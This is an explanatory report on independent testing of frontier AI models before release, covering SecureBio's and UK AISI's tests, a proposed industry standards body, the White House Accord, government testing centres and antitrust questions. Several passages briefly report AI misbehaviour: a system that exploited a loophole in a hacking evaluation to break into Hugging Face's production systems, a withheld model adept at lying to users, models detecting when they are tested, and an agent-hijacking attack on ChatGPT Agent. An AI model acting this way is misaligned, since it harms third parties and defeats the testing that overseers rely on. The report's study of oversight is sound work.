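# Standards bodies and independent testing for frontier AI before release: proposals, funding and staffing

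## What independent testing before release is and who does it now

Independent testing before release means that people outside the company that built an AI model examine it before the public can use it. They look for dangerous abilities, such as helping with hacking or biological weapons, as well as unintended behaviour and weaknesses in the safeguards. As of December 2026, the largest developers all allow some of this testing, almost entirely by choice. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would make it regular or compulsory, but they differ on who should set the tests, run them, pay for them and act on the results.

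### One model's path to release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, on 17 November 2026. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies how AI could help people misuse biology, had been testing it for most of the three weeks before. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its access began on 26 October, and it sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October.

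Those findings included a gap in the model's training to decline harmful requests, which is one of its two layers of protection. The other is a set of separate filter programs, called classifiers, that block such requests. With the biology filters off, the model refused 2.1% of requests on one of SecureBio's benchmarks, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. OpenAI sent new launch candidates on 6 November, and an updated version, with the filters still off, refused every request on the same benchmark. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Versions with the full public safeguards had refused throughout, so the gap mattered only for someone who got round the filters or for a trusted customer who had them switched off.

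SecureBio's three weeks were one part of a longer process. After training a model, a developer usually uses it inside the company first. For the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI described an evaluation of alignment (whether the model acts as its makers intend) that could block even internal use. OpenAI ran that evaluation itself and also made the final decision on risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the report on testing that accompanies the model, came out on release day. The newsletter writer thezvi quotes the risk ratings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*: "Critical" for cybersecurity, "High" for biology and chemistry, and "High" for the ability to improve AI, all on OpenAI's own scale.

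Testing continues after a model is released. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tested GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated company network that the institute had expected no 2026 model to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model, tested without the public version's guardrails, broke in on all 12 attempts. The public learned of the result after the release.

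An outsider can test a nearly finished model with its safeguards off to learn what it can do, the launch version to learn whether the safeguards hold, or the product already on sale. Testers are most likely to miss the launch version, because developers keep changing it. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, UK AISI could not properly test the final safeguards. OpenAI said its own attack exercises had confirmed that its fix worked, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objected that the public had only the company's word for it.

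### What the terms mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its time, but the exact definition varies. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adds that such systems may have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten society at large. A US executive order of June 2026 relies on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, according to *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026).

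Pre-deployment evaluation is the testing of a frontier model and its safeguards before release. An audit is broader. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an outside party using deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to check its systems and practices against relevant standards. An auditor may run model tests but will also want governance records and interviews with staff. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra was an evaluation and did not assess how well OpenAI guards the model against theft.

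A standards body decides what developers or evaluators must test, how, and what result is good enough. AI has only the beginnings of one. Several evaluation groups have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary set of minimum operating conditions. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), it covers the conditions of an evaluation and conflicts of interest. It does not set how dangerous a model can be and still go on sale, which each developer decides for itself.

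### Five jobs

"Independent testing" often refers to five jobs: writing the standard, running the tests, approving the evaluators, deciding on release and enforcing that decision. Different institutions can do these jobs.

OpenAI set its own standard for GPT-6.2 Astra, classifying the model by thresholds it had written. OpenAI, SecureBio and UK AISI all ran tests, and no authority had to approve the evaluators as competent or independent. OpenAI alone decided whether to release the model, so there was no outside decision to enforce.

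Arrangements for setting standards and testing against them vary. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) compares AI with road safety, where one US agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the national standards. In February 2025 the US government's AI testing institute authorised a private company, Scale AI, to test models on its behalf, against criteria that the two would develop together. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a single body, funded by the leading developers, to set standards and test models.

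The division affects what a tester gets to see. Developers frequently give the US government's testers models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to CAISI, the centre that runs those tests. They might give less access if the same testers could forbid the release. But if a tester has no influence over the release, the developer can ignore its report.

### Why outsiders

A developer makes money by releasing its model, so it has a financial incentive not to find reasons to hold it back. This can affect testing even if nobody cheats, because the company decides how hard to look and when to stop. Brundage and colleagues call this companies "grading their own homework". Developers do sometimes delay or withhold models over safety or security concerns. OpenAI slowed GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) and then withheld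 its successor, GPT-6.1, over security worries (Hale, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, 2026). But outsiders cannot judge how many other models should have been delayed or withheld and were not.

Outside testers also find flaws that developers miss. In July 2025, US government testers found two previously unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents and produced an attack that worked about half the time. This account comes from the developer's own report, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), which presents the episode as a success for voluntary cooperation.

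Another complaint is that results from different companies can't be compared. Evaluators told NPR that no standards govern what a report on a model includes or leaves out, and system cards can give little detail on how the developer reached a result. An outside group that runs the same test on every company's models avoids this problem. SecureBio, for example, can compare GPT-6.2 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the same virology test.

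An old argument for inspection is that a company has too little reason to prevent damage when it bears only part of it. In July 2026, a system using OpenAI's models found a loophole during an evaluation of its hacking ability and got into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Taylor writes that Hugging Face contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own testing. The argument fits this case only partly, because the harm came during a test rather than after a release, and an outside examination in the last weeks before launch would have come too late.

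### Why not

Testing takes time that developers do not want to give. Under the AEF-1 standard, testers need 20 business days or more in many cases, NPR reports, while SecureBio got four for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI began releasing that model on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, less than eleven weeks later. A four-week test of a finished model would take more than a third of that time, and would delay useful products as well as dangerous ones. Some of the testing can overlap with development, as it did for GPT-6.2 Astra, but then the model changes while it is being tested.

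Leaks are a worry because a thorough evaluator needs the most dangerous version of the model. SecureBio had one with no biological safeguards. Each outside organisation with such access is another target for thieves. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and security testers, and they suggest showing the most sensitive material on site, to a few people under strict non-disclosure terms. Their reply addresses the commercial worry better than the security one, because a leaked model, unlike leaked accounts, could be used in an attack.

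Publishing the tests risks showing adversaries what to evade. Taylor answers that cryptography settled this long ago, with public algorithms that everyone trusts. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a good cipher stays secure after publication as long as its key is secret, whereas a published test question can end up in the next model's training data.

Testing also has real costs. Brundage and colleagues, who want more auditing, concede that its cost rises with the confidence sought and that automation will not eliminate it. The size of the benefit to developers or the public is uncertain. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the test setting, although he also thinks there is now strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for long-term ends. Models increasingly detect when they are being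 tested. OpenAI, as quoted by thezvi, reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra.

Finally, compulsory testing could entrench the largest firms. The richest companies can most easily afford a fixed cost, and established firms have the staff to sit on the committees that write standards. Taylor says the Hassabis plan "places the measurement inside the institutions being measured". Limiting the requirement to frontier models would spare most small developers, but not one about to become a serious rival. The size of the effect is a guess, because no law yet imposes a general requirement for outside testing.

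### Who tests now

| Tester | Main subjects | Legal basis | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | All risks they choose to track | Control of the model; their own safety policies | Yes |
| CAISI, US Commerce Department | Cyber, chemical and biological risks | Voluntary agreements with developers | No |
| UK AISI | Cyber risks, safeguards, alignment | Voluntary agreements with developers | No |
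| Non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio | Autonomy, alignment, biology | Terms agreed with each developer | No |
| Commercial testers, such as Scale AI and Accenture | Reasoning and coding; safety practices | Contracts with a developer or a government body | No |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) changed its name to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Its agreements refer to "voluntary product improvements" and give it no veto. OpenAI also calls its arrangements with CAISI and UK AISI voluntary.

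The US government has other ways to restrict who gets a model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department temporarily imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic, after a dispute over the company's models and the Pentagon, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*. That same month, only customers whom the White House had approved could use OpenAI's new model at first, according to thezvi's *GPT-5.6*. Neither action gave a testing centre the authority to fail a model.

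Non-profits and commercial testers need the developer's invitation to test a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists Apollo Research and UK AISI among the outside evaluators of that model's alignment. But developers can limit such access or do without the evaluators, as the Associated Press observes. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would place evaluators inside the company with access like that of employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products. Days later, more than 100 signatories endorsed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which would bar embedded evaluators from having other significant business with the developer. The Accenture arrangement seems hard to reconcile with that condition.

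European law comes closest to requiring independent testing. NPR reports that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators without requiring them, while *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) says that the Act's Code of Practice requires independent assessment in certain cases. Both can be true because the code is voluntary and binds only the companies that sign it. In the United States, executives of six companies pledged in late September 2026 to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. That pledge is also voluntary, and the administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

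### Earlier plans

Gruetzemacher and colleagues wanted an international consortium to do much of this work. In September 2023 they listed six publicly known outside evaluators, including Apollo Research, RAND and the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR. They thought the field was too narrow, badly coordinated and subject to perverse incentives. The consortium would have brought developers and evaluators into one organisation that prioritised evaluations, delegated them to evaluators it had accredited, and produced standards. They planned to begin with consultation and workshops and finish with a funded launch. None of today's testers works under such a body, and there is still no accreditation for evaluators.

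Governments built national institutes instead. Taylor, who helped set up the US institute in 2023, says its own consortium of more than 200 organisations spread useful norms on child safety, biodefence and the labelling of synthetic media. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the institute in August 2024, and that in November it published its first joint evaluation with its British counterpart, of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute is now called CAISSI, its third name. Taylor regrets that it never had the money or access to place teams inside the developers. Embedded evaluators did arrive in September 2026, but Anthropic picked the firm that would supply them.

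## Standards bodies funded by the AI industry

Developers would have less say over who tests them if they all answered to one body with its own rules and staff. US stockbrokers have had such a body for decades. They now pay for the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit corporation that writes rules for them, inspects them and can put a firm out of business. The largest AI developers have been discussing a similar body since July 2026, but it so far lacks the legal backing that gives FINRA its power.

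### How FINRA works

The Securities Exchange Act requires nearly all firms that trade securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is in practice the only one available. Membership was optional when Congress authorised these associations in 1938, although the law let members deny outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983.

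FINRA drafts its own rules, but most need approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets. Under the Securities Exchange Act, the SEC publishes a proposal for comment and then decides whether it is consistent with the act. This can take 240 days for a contested rule. The act also allows the SEC to rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

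FINRA's examiners inspect member firms on a regular cycle, and riskier firms more often. They can demand documents and testimony from a firm or anyone who works there. FINRA has no subpoena power, but a broker who refuses can lose the right to work in the industry. Here the statute imposes only a general duty to enforce securities law and FINRA's own rules against members. The power to demand documents comes from a FINRA rule that the SEC approved.

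Most FINRA disciplinary cases end in a settlement. In the others, a hearing panel, usually a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry, can censure, fine, suspend or expel a firm and can bar an individual. The statute authorizes these sanctions and requires specific charges, a chance to answer them and a written record. FINRA relies on the threat of exclusion to collect fines, because a federal appeals court held in *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011) that it could not sue for them.

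A firm that loses can appeal to a council inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. FINRA's rules create the internal appeal, and the statute guarantees the other two. The SEC can also punish FINRA by removing its directors or withdrawing its registration.

Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, overstates the case by calling the SEC the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission supervises a similar body for futures traders, and the federal energy regulator supervises a private organisation that sets reliability standards for the power grid. Congress passed a law for each of these industries but has passed none for AI developers.

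### The Hassabis plan

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a FINRA-like body for frontier AI, funded mostly by the industry. He stopped running Google's AI efforts in August and is now DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

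The June dispute over Anthropic's models had helped Hassabis's case. An export-control order froze the company's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established procedure. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. He had already briefed the administration, other developers and European officials, and hoped to have the body running by the end of the year.

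Under the plan, a board with a majority of independent members would run the body. The body's staff would choose benchmarks and set a threshold for each, and any model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". Developers would at first share these models voluntarily "up to 30 days before release". Kahn describes this as at least 30 days, which would be a much stronger commitment, because Hassabis's wording would allow a developer to share its model only two days before launch.

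The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other high-risk areas, along with signs of deception and attempts to get round safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help where national security was involved. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass before its developer could release it in the US market. Hassabis does not specify who would decide that the process had met that standard, or on what evidence. He adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough.

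| Element | FINRA | Hassabis's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Nearly all firms that trade securities for the public, by statute | Developers of models above a benchmark threshold, voluntarily at first |
| Board | More public than industry members | Majority independent, with industry, government and open-source members |
| Rules | FINRA drafts them and the SEC approves them | The body writes the tests and updates them, perhaps quarterly |
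| Inspection | Regular examinations of firms | Tests of each frontier model, up to 30 days before release |
| Sanctions | Fines, suspension, expulsion | None at first; later, no US release without a pass |
| Appeals | Internal council, SEC, federal court | Not specified |
| Emergency power | Short trading halts at preset triggers | Coordination of a slowdown, with no stated trigger |

Requiring models to pass a test before release is the part of the proposal least like FINRA's ordinary work. FINRA licenses firms and people and polices their conduct, but it does not test every investment before a broker can sell it. A body that had to approve each new model would work more like a drug regulator. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has asked for something similar, a government agency with the power to block unsafe models.

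The process for approving FINRA's rules is also too slow for this purpose. If the SEC needed 240 days to approve a disputed test, two or three quarterly updates would fall due before it had finished. The overseeing agency would probably have to approve general rules and leave the tests to the standards body's staff, which would give a private organisation more discretion than FINRA has over its rules.

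The closest equivalent in finance to the slowdown is the trading halt. When the S&P 500 share index falls 7% in a day, US stock trading normally stops for 15 minutes, and FINRA's rules extend the halt to off-exchange trades. Everyone knows that threshold in advance, but Hassabis gives no measure for starting or ending a slowdown in AI development, which could last months.

### The stalled order and the private plan

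Many of Hassabis's rivals liked the idea. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed it, that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it "thoughtful" and that Elon Musk thought it was a good starting point. David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who had generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to having the government regulate frontier AI directly.

The White House was considering a similar plan. According to Kahn's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, unnamed sources said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop it, that the president's chief of staff was reviewing it and that the SEC would oversee the new body. Officials drafted an executive order, but it stalled. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan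 a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, writes that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration. Both explanations come from the same report by The Information, a technology news site, and they are compatible. According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the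 end of the year or early in 2027. They had provisionally named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA).

SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. It would also set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. Some members doubted that CAISSI, the government's testing centre, had the resources to test increasingly complex models. The doubt is reasonable, since CAISSI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press. These members wanted tests in addition to the government's, but no one had settled how to divide the work.

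ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that the companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive. Other candidates included Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden, although according to 李 the group had not yet contacted everyone on its list.

OpenAI confirmed that the companies were working together, but the other details come from one report with unnamed sources. SAFA does not appear to have launched by 4 December 2026. Its plans also don't include a supervisor like the one that distinguishes FINRA from an ordinary trade association, and Stan notes that the reports don't specify SAFA's enforcement powers.

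### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information's report, the administration took a different route. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the pledge on outside auditors mentioned earlier. They promised to monitor what their models can do and how they behave, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from breaking into computer systems. They also agreed to outside assessment and to have an independent committee of each company's board review progress. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

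The White House AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and met the companies on 3 December to set dates. According to the White House's account of the meeting, carried by CNA, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim to have" its board committee meet. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as "nonbinding".

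A company must hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards have to exist, so at first the auditor will have little to check except the company's own plans. The controls must monitor models in "critical areas". IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) reports that no one has fully defined these areas, but Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* lists cybersecurity and biology among them.

According to Folha de Pernambuco, the signatories agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum and stressed the need for standards on auditing internal controls. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded the Forum in 2023 to work on frontier safety and industry standards. It is a membership group and, unlike FINRA, cannot compel anyone to join or punish a member. 李 describes SAFA as an attempt to build a stronger body that could take a direct part in testing. The Forum may take on some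 of SAFA's intended work, or may only serve as a meeting place until SAFA exists. The accord does not commit the companies to independent tests of each model before release.

### No sanction without a statute

A broker expelled by FINRA has to stop trading, but a developer expelled by SAFA could still release its model. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer who now runs the research nonprofit LawZero, raised this problem in response to the original plan. According to Kahn, Bengio accepted the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, with independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

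Hassabis told Axios that being a tested frontier developer would be a "prestige kind of asset". Large customers, insurers and government buyers could also require developers to pass the tests, which would make it expensive to refuse testing. These incentives would work best on companies that expected to pass. A developer with a valuable model that was likely to fail could find it cheaper to leave the scheme.

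The alternative is to begin with a voluntary body and legislate later, once the tests have proved useful. FINRA's history offers some support, since membership became compulsory 45 years after the first associations formed. But brokers had federal supervision from the start, and a law made it costly for them not to join. In AI, several bipartisan bills would require independent audits or evaluations before release, but Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none has become law.

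The November elections somewhat improved their chances. Democrats will hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. He thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster, because many Republicans also want action. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, it would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects a standalone bill either to fall short or to become too weak to be of much use, and suggests attaching AI measures to legislation that has to pass.

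A statute would not guarantee vigorous enforcement either. Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief at FINRA, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages would rather pay one occasionally than pay for compliance. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" to warn off investors. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, though by SLCG's own analysis at least 13 deserved it. SLCG has a stake in the issue because it advises firms that litigate over securities, but Bennett's complaint also suggests that enforcement is weak. A frontier developer could earn far more from an early release than it would lose to a fine of a few million dollars, so the power to withhold a pass would matter much more than the power to fine.

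### Public power in private hands

Making the pass compulsory would raise a constitutional problem that a voluntary SAFA avoids. Congress can use private bodies to help regulate an industry, but a government agency must keep control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and their miners set wages and hours for everyone else in the industry. Four years later it upheld a scheme in which coal producers proposed prices and a federal agency made the final decision.

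Courts are still working out what FINRA can do without SEC review. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track hearing until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the firm might go out of business before the SEC ruled. The ruling was preliminary and covered only expulsion.

Refusing to pass a frontier model would have a similar effect, because the model would stay off the market while its developer appealed. A compulsory AI body would therefore be safer if it only recommended refusals and left the decision to an agency. The review would also have to be quick. OpenAI released its last two flagship models less than eleven weeks apart, so a company could have a better model ready before an appeal of several months ended.

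Congress may be able to fix a law that puts a private regulator under too little government oversight, as it did in horse racing. In 2022 an appeals court struck down a law that gave a private authority control over racing safety, mainly because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which nominally supervised the authority, could not change its rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023, although lawsuits over enforcement continued.

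If a government agency makes the final decision under the Hassabis plan, it needs enough expertise to disagree with the private body. The SEC, which would have overseen the body under the plan Bloomberg described, specializes in securities markets, and CAISI is small. An industry-funded body is attractive partly because it spares the government from building its own large team of testers, but the government would still have to build a team that could check the body's work.

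The president could not have made membership of the standards body compulsory for every developer by executive order without a statute to rely on, though he could have told agencies to cooperate with the body or to favour its members as suppliers. The June order against Anthropic used export-control law, which gives powers to the Commerce Department but none to a private standards body.

### Antitrust

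The companies that would found SAFA compete with one another, and US antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors. Amodei asked in September for a narrow waiver so that frontier developers could coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that doing both could look like "moat digging", according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

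Companies have used safety standards against competitors before. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, a private society, wrote the safety code for boilers. An executive of a leading manufacturer sat on one of its committees and helped obtain a letter, sent on the society's behalf, suggesting that a rival's device was unsafe. The manufacturer's salesmen then used the letter to win customers. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable. An AI standards body could do similar damage with a benchmark that favored its founders' safeguards, even if each question looked reasonable.

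FINRA is partly protected from antitrust claims because the SEC supervises it. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to apply antitrust law to commission rates fixed jointly by the exchange's members, because the SEC had authority over those rates and actively reviewed them. If SAFA's founders went ahead without federal oversight, they would give up the argument that protects FINRA, their model.

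A 2004 US law partly protects standards organisations from antitrust liability. It limits the damages they can face if they disclose their work to the authorities, and requires courts to weigh a standard's benefits along with its harms. It does not protect the companies that take part. Publishing a common method for testing whether a model helps with bioweapons would carry little antitrust risk, especially if smaller developers could help to write it. Agreeing to refuse business to anyone who failed the test would be riskier.

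The slowdown is the hardest part to defend, because competitors would be agreeing to delay better products. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a version of it, reported in Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*. Developers would agree on capability limits and stay within them until researchers' ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a specific milestone. The main measure would be perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The limits would supply the trigger that Hassabis left out but would make the restraint on competition explicit, though a waiver could make that restraint legal. Ferguson's suspicion would be less justified if an agency set the limits and could lift them, and more justified if the leading companies set them for everyone.

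### Open-weight developers

Some companies release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. 李 reports that SAFA's first round of evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-model developers, but could cover them later if their models reached the threshold. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA could become a new barrier to entry and make it hard for competitors, especially open-model developers, to help set the standards. Gomez made a similar complaint about the leading developers' safety plans in a blog post quoted by The Straits Times. He accepted that AI needs guardrails, but asked who would draft them, who would have a say and whose interests they would serve.

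Some likely standards would also be harder for open developers to meet. A developer that serves its model from its own computers can filter requests and fix a flaw after release. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, and users can remove the model's safeguards. Hassabis expects developers to help deal with critical vulnerabilities after release, which an open developer could only partly do. It might still be fair to test open-weight models more strictly, because their flaws are permanent.

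His answer is to include open-source representatives on the board, apply the same threshold to every model (open or closed, American or foreign), and exempt models below the frontier. The exemption would spare most startups and academic researchers the cost of testing. As The Information described it, SAFA offers fewer such protections, since its membership rules were still undecided and its three founders were making the early decisions.

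Leaving open models out would also weaken the case for the body. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous hacking abilities, and far graver biological and nuclear threats, could exist in open-source models beyond any government's control within 18 months. In July, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Requiring models to pass testing could keep such a model off American cloud services, but people elsewhere could still download it, and a government that developed a model for its own military would have no reason to submit it.

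### Zuckerberg and Huang

Zuckerberg and Huang do not think the industry needs a new body. Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, and wants each company to be responsible for its own products. Huang calls warnings of human extinction unscientific and opposes new AI regulation, although he told the New York Times that a company that cannot contain its experiments should shut down. Both also have commercial reasons to resist, since Meta competes with SAFA's founders and Nvidia sells chips to most of the industry.

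OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is the best recent evidence for Zuckerberg's view. OpenAI found in its own tests that the model was adept at lying to users, and its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". No outside body forced the decision, which came after months of public alarm over escaped agents. AI companies also face pressure from lawsuits. California has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other alleged failings, and Anthropic warned investors before its stock-market listing about "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

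However, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff warnings about security months before that break-in. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives pushing for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. A lawsuit can punish such a decision only after the harm, and the courts have not settled who is liable when an AI agent acts on its own. Huang's position that a company should shut down if it cannot contain its experiments also requires some kind of outsider, because the company is badly placed to determine that it has lost control.

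The two men did sign the accord, which Zuckerberg called "a start". Companies could also test one another instead of creating a new body. Musk has suggested that rivals do this before each release, and a rival would have a strong incentive to look hard for flaws. OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement of this kind, according to Fladgate, but it would cover only models already on sale.

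## Government testing centres and release powers

A private standards body would need a government agency behind it to keep a model off the market. A government can also test models itself, as the United States and Britain already do. Under the weakest arrangement, it tests only what a developer agrees to show it. A law could go further by making tests compulsory, delaying release during testing, letting officials ask a judge to block a model, or banning all unlicensed models. The United States has relied mostly on developers' consent, but in June 2026 it used export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw two models.

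### Testing by consent

CAISI works through voluntary agreements with developers. The first, with OpenAI and Anthropic, provided for access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 the centre added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI also said it had renegotiated the older agreements to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan, so a change of government had already led to changes in the terms.

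Developers often give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and the agreements let it test them in classified facilities. This helps because a tester may have to compare a model's advice on a weapon with research that the government does not publish to judge whether the advice would work. Experts from other agencies can take part through a task force that CAISI convenes. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May. Some seem to have covered models already on sale, and the total does not show how often a developer changed something as a result.

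The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing results and left out other frontier companies. The newer agreements cover some of those companies. According to FedScoop, Congress has not formally authorised CAISI, although a draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would do so. A June bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would write a process for voluntary agreements into law, which would make the testing harder to abolish but leave developers free to decline it.

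UK AISI is in a similar position. The British government set it up in 2023 as a research organisation and said at the time that it would not be a regulator. No statute lets it demand a model or forbid a release, so it depends on voluntary agreements and on staying useful to the companies that sign them. When it had trouble testing GPT-5.5's final safeguards, for example, OpenAI could release the model whether or not the institute had finished.

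Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, brought in the National Security Agency (NSA) as a second American tester on 2 June 2026. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark for hacking ability and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines whether a model is above the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model".

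A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. These partners are the first outside customers, and may get the model well before the public does. Every step is voluntary, and the order states that it does not create a compulsory licence or clearance. The order deals only with hacking, so dangerous knowledge of biology would not make a model qualify.

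Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the agencies finished the framework by their August deadline. The Congressional Research Service had already listed three ways the framework could miss a dangerous model: a major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short. Because the benchmark is secret, outsiders will struggle to tell whether any of these has happened.

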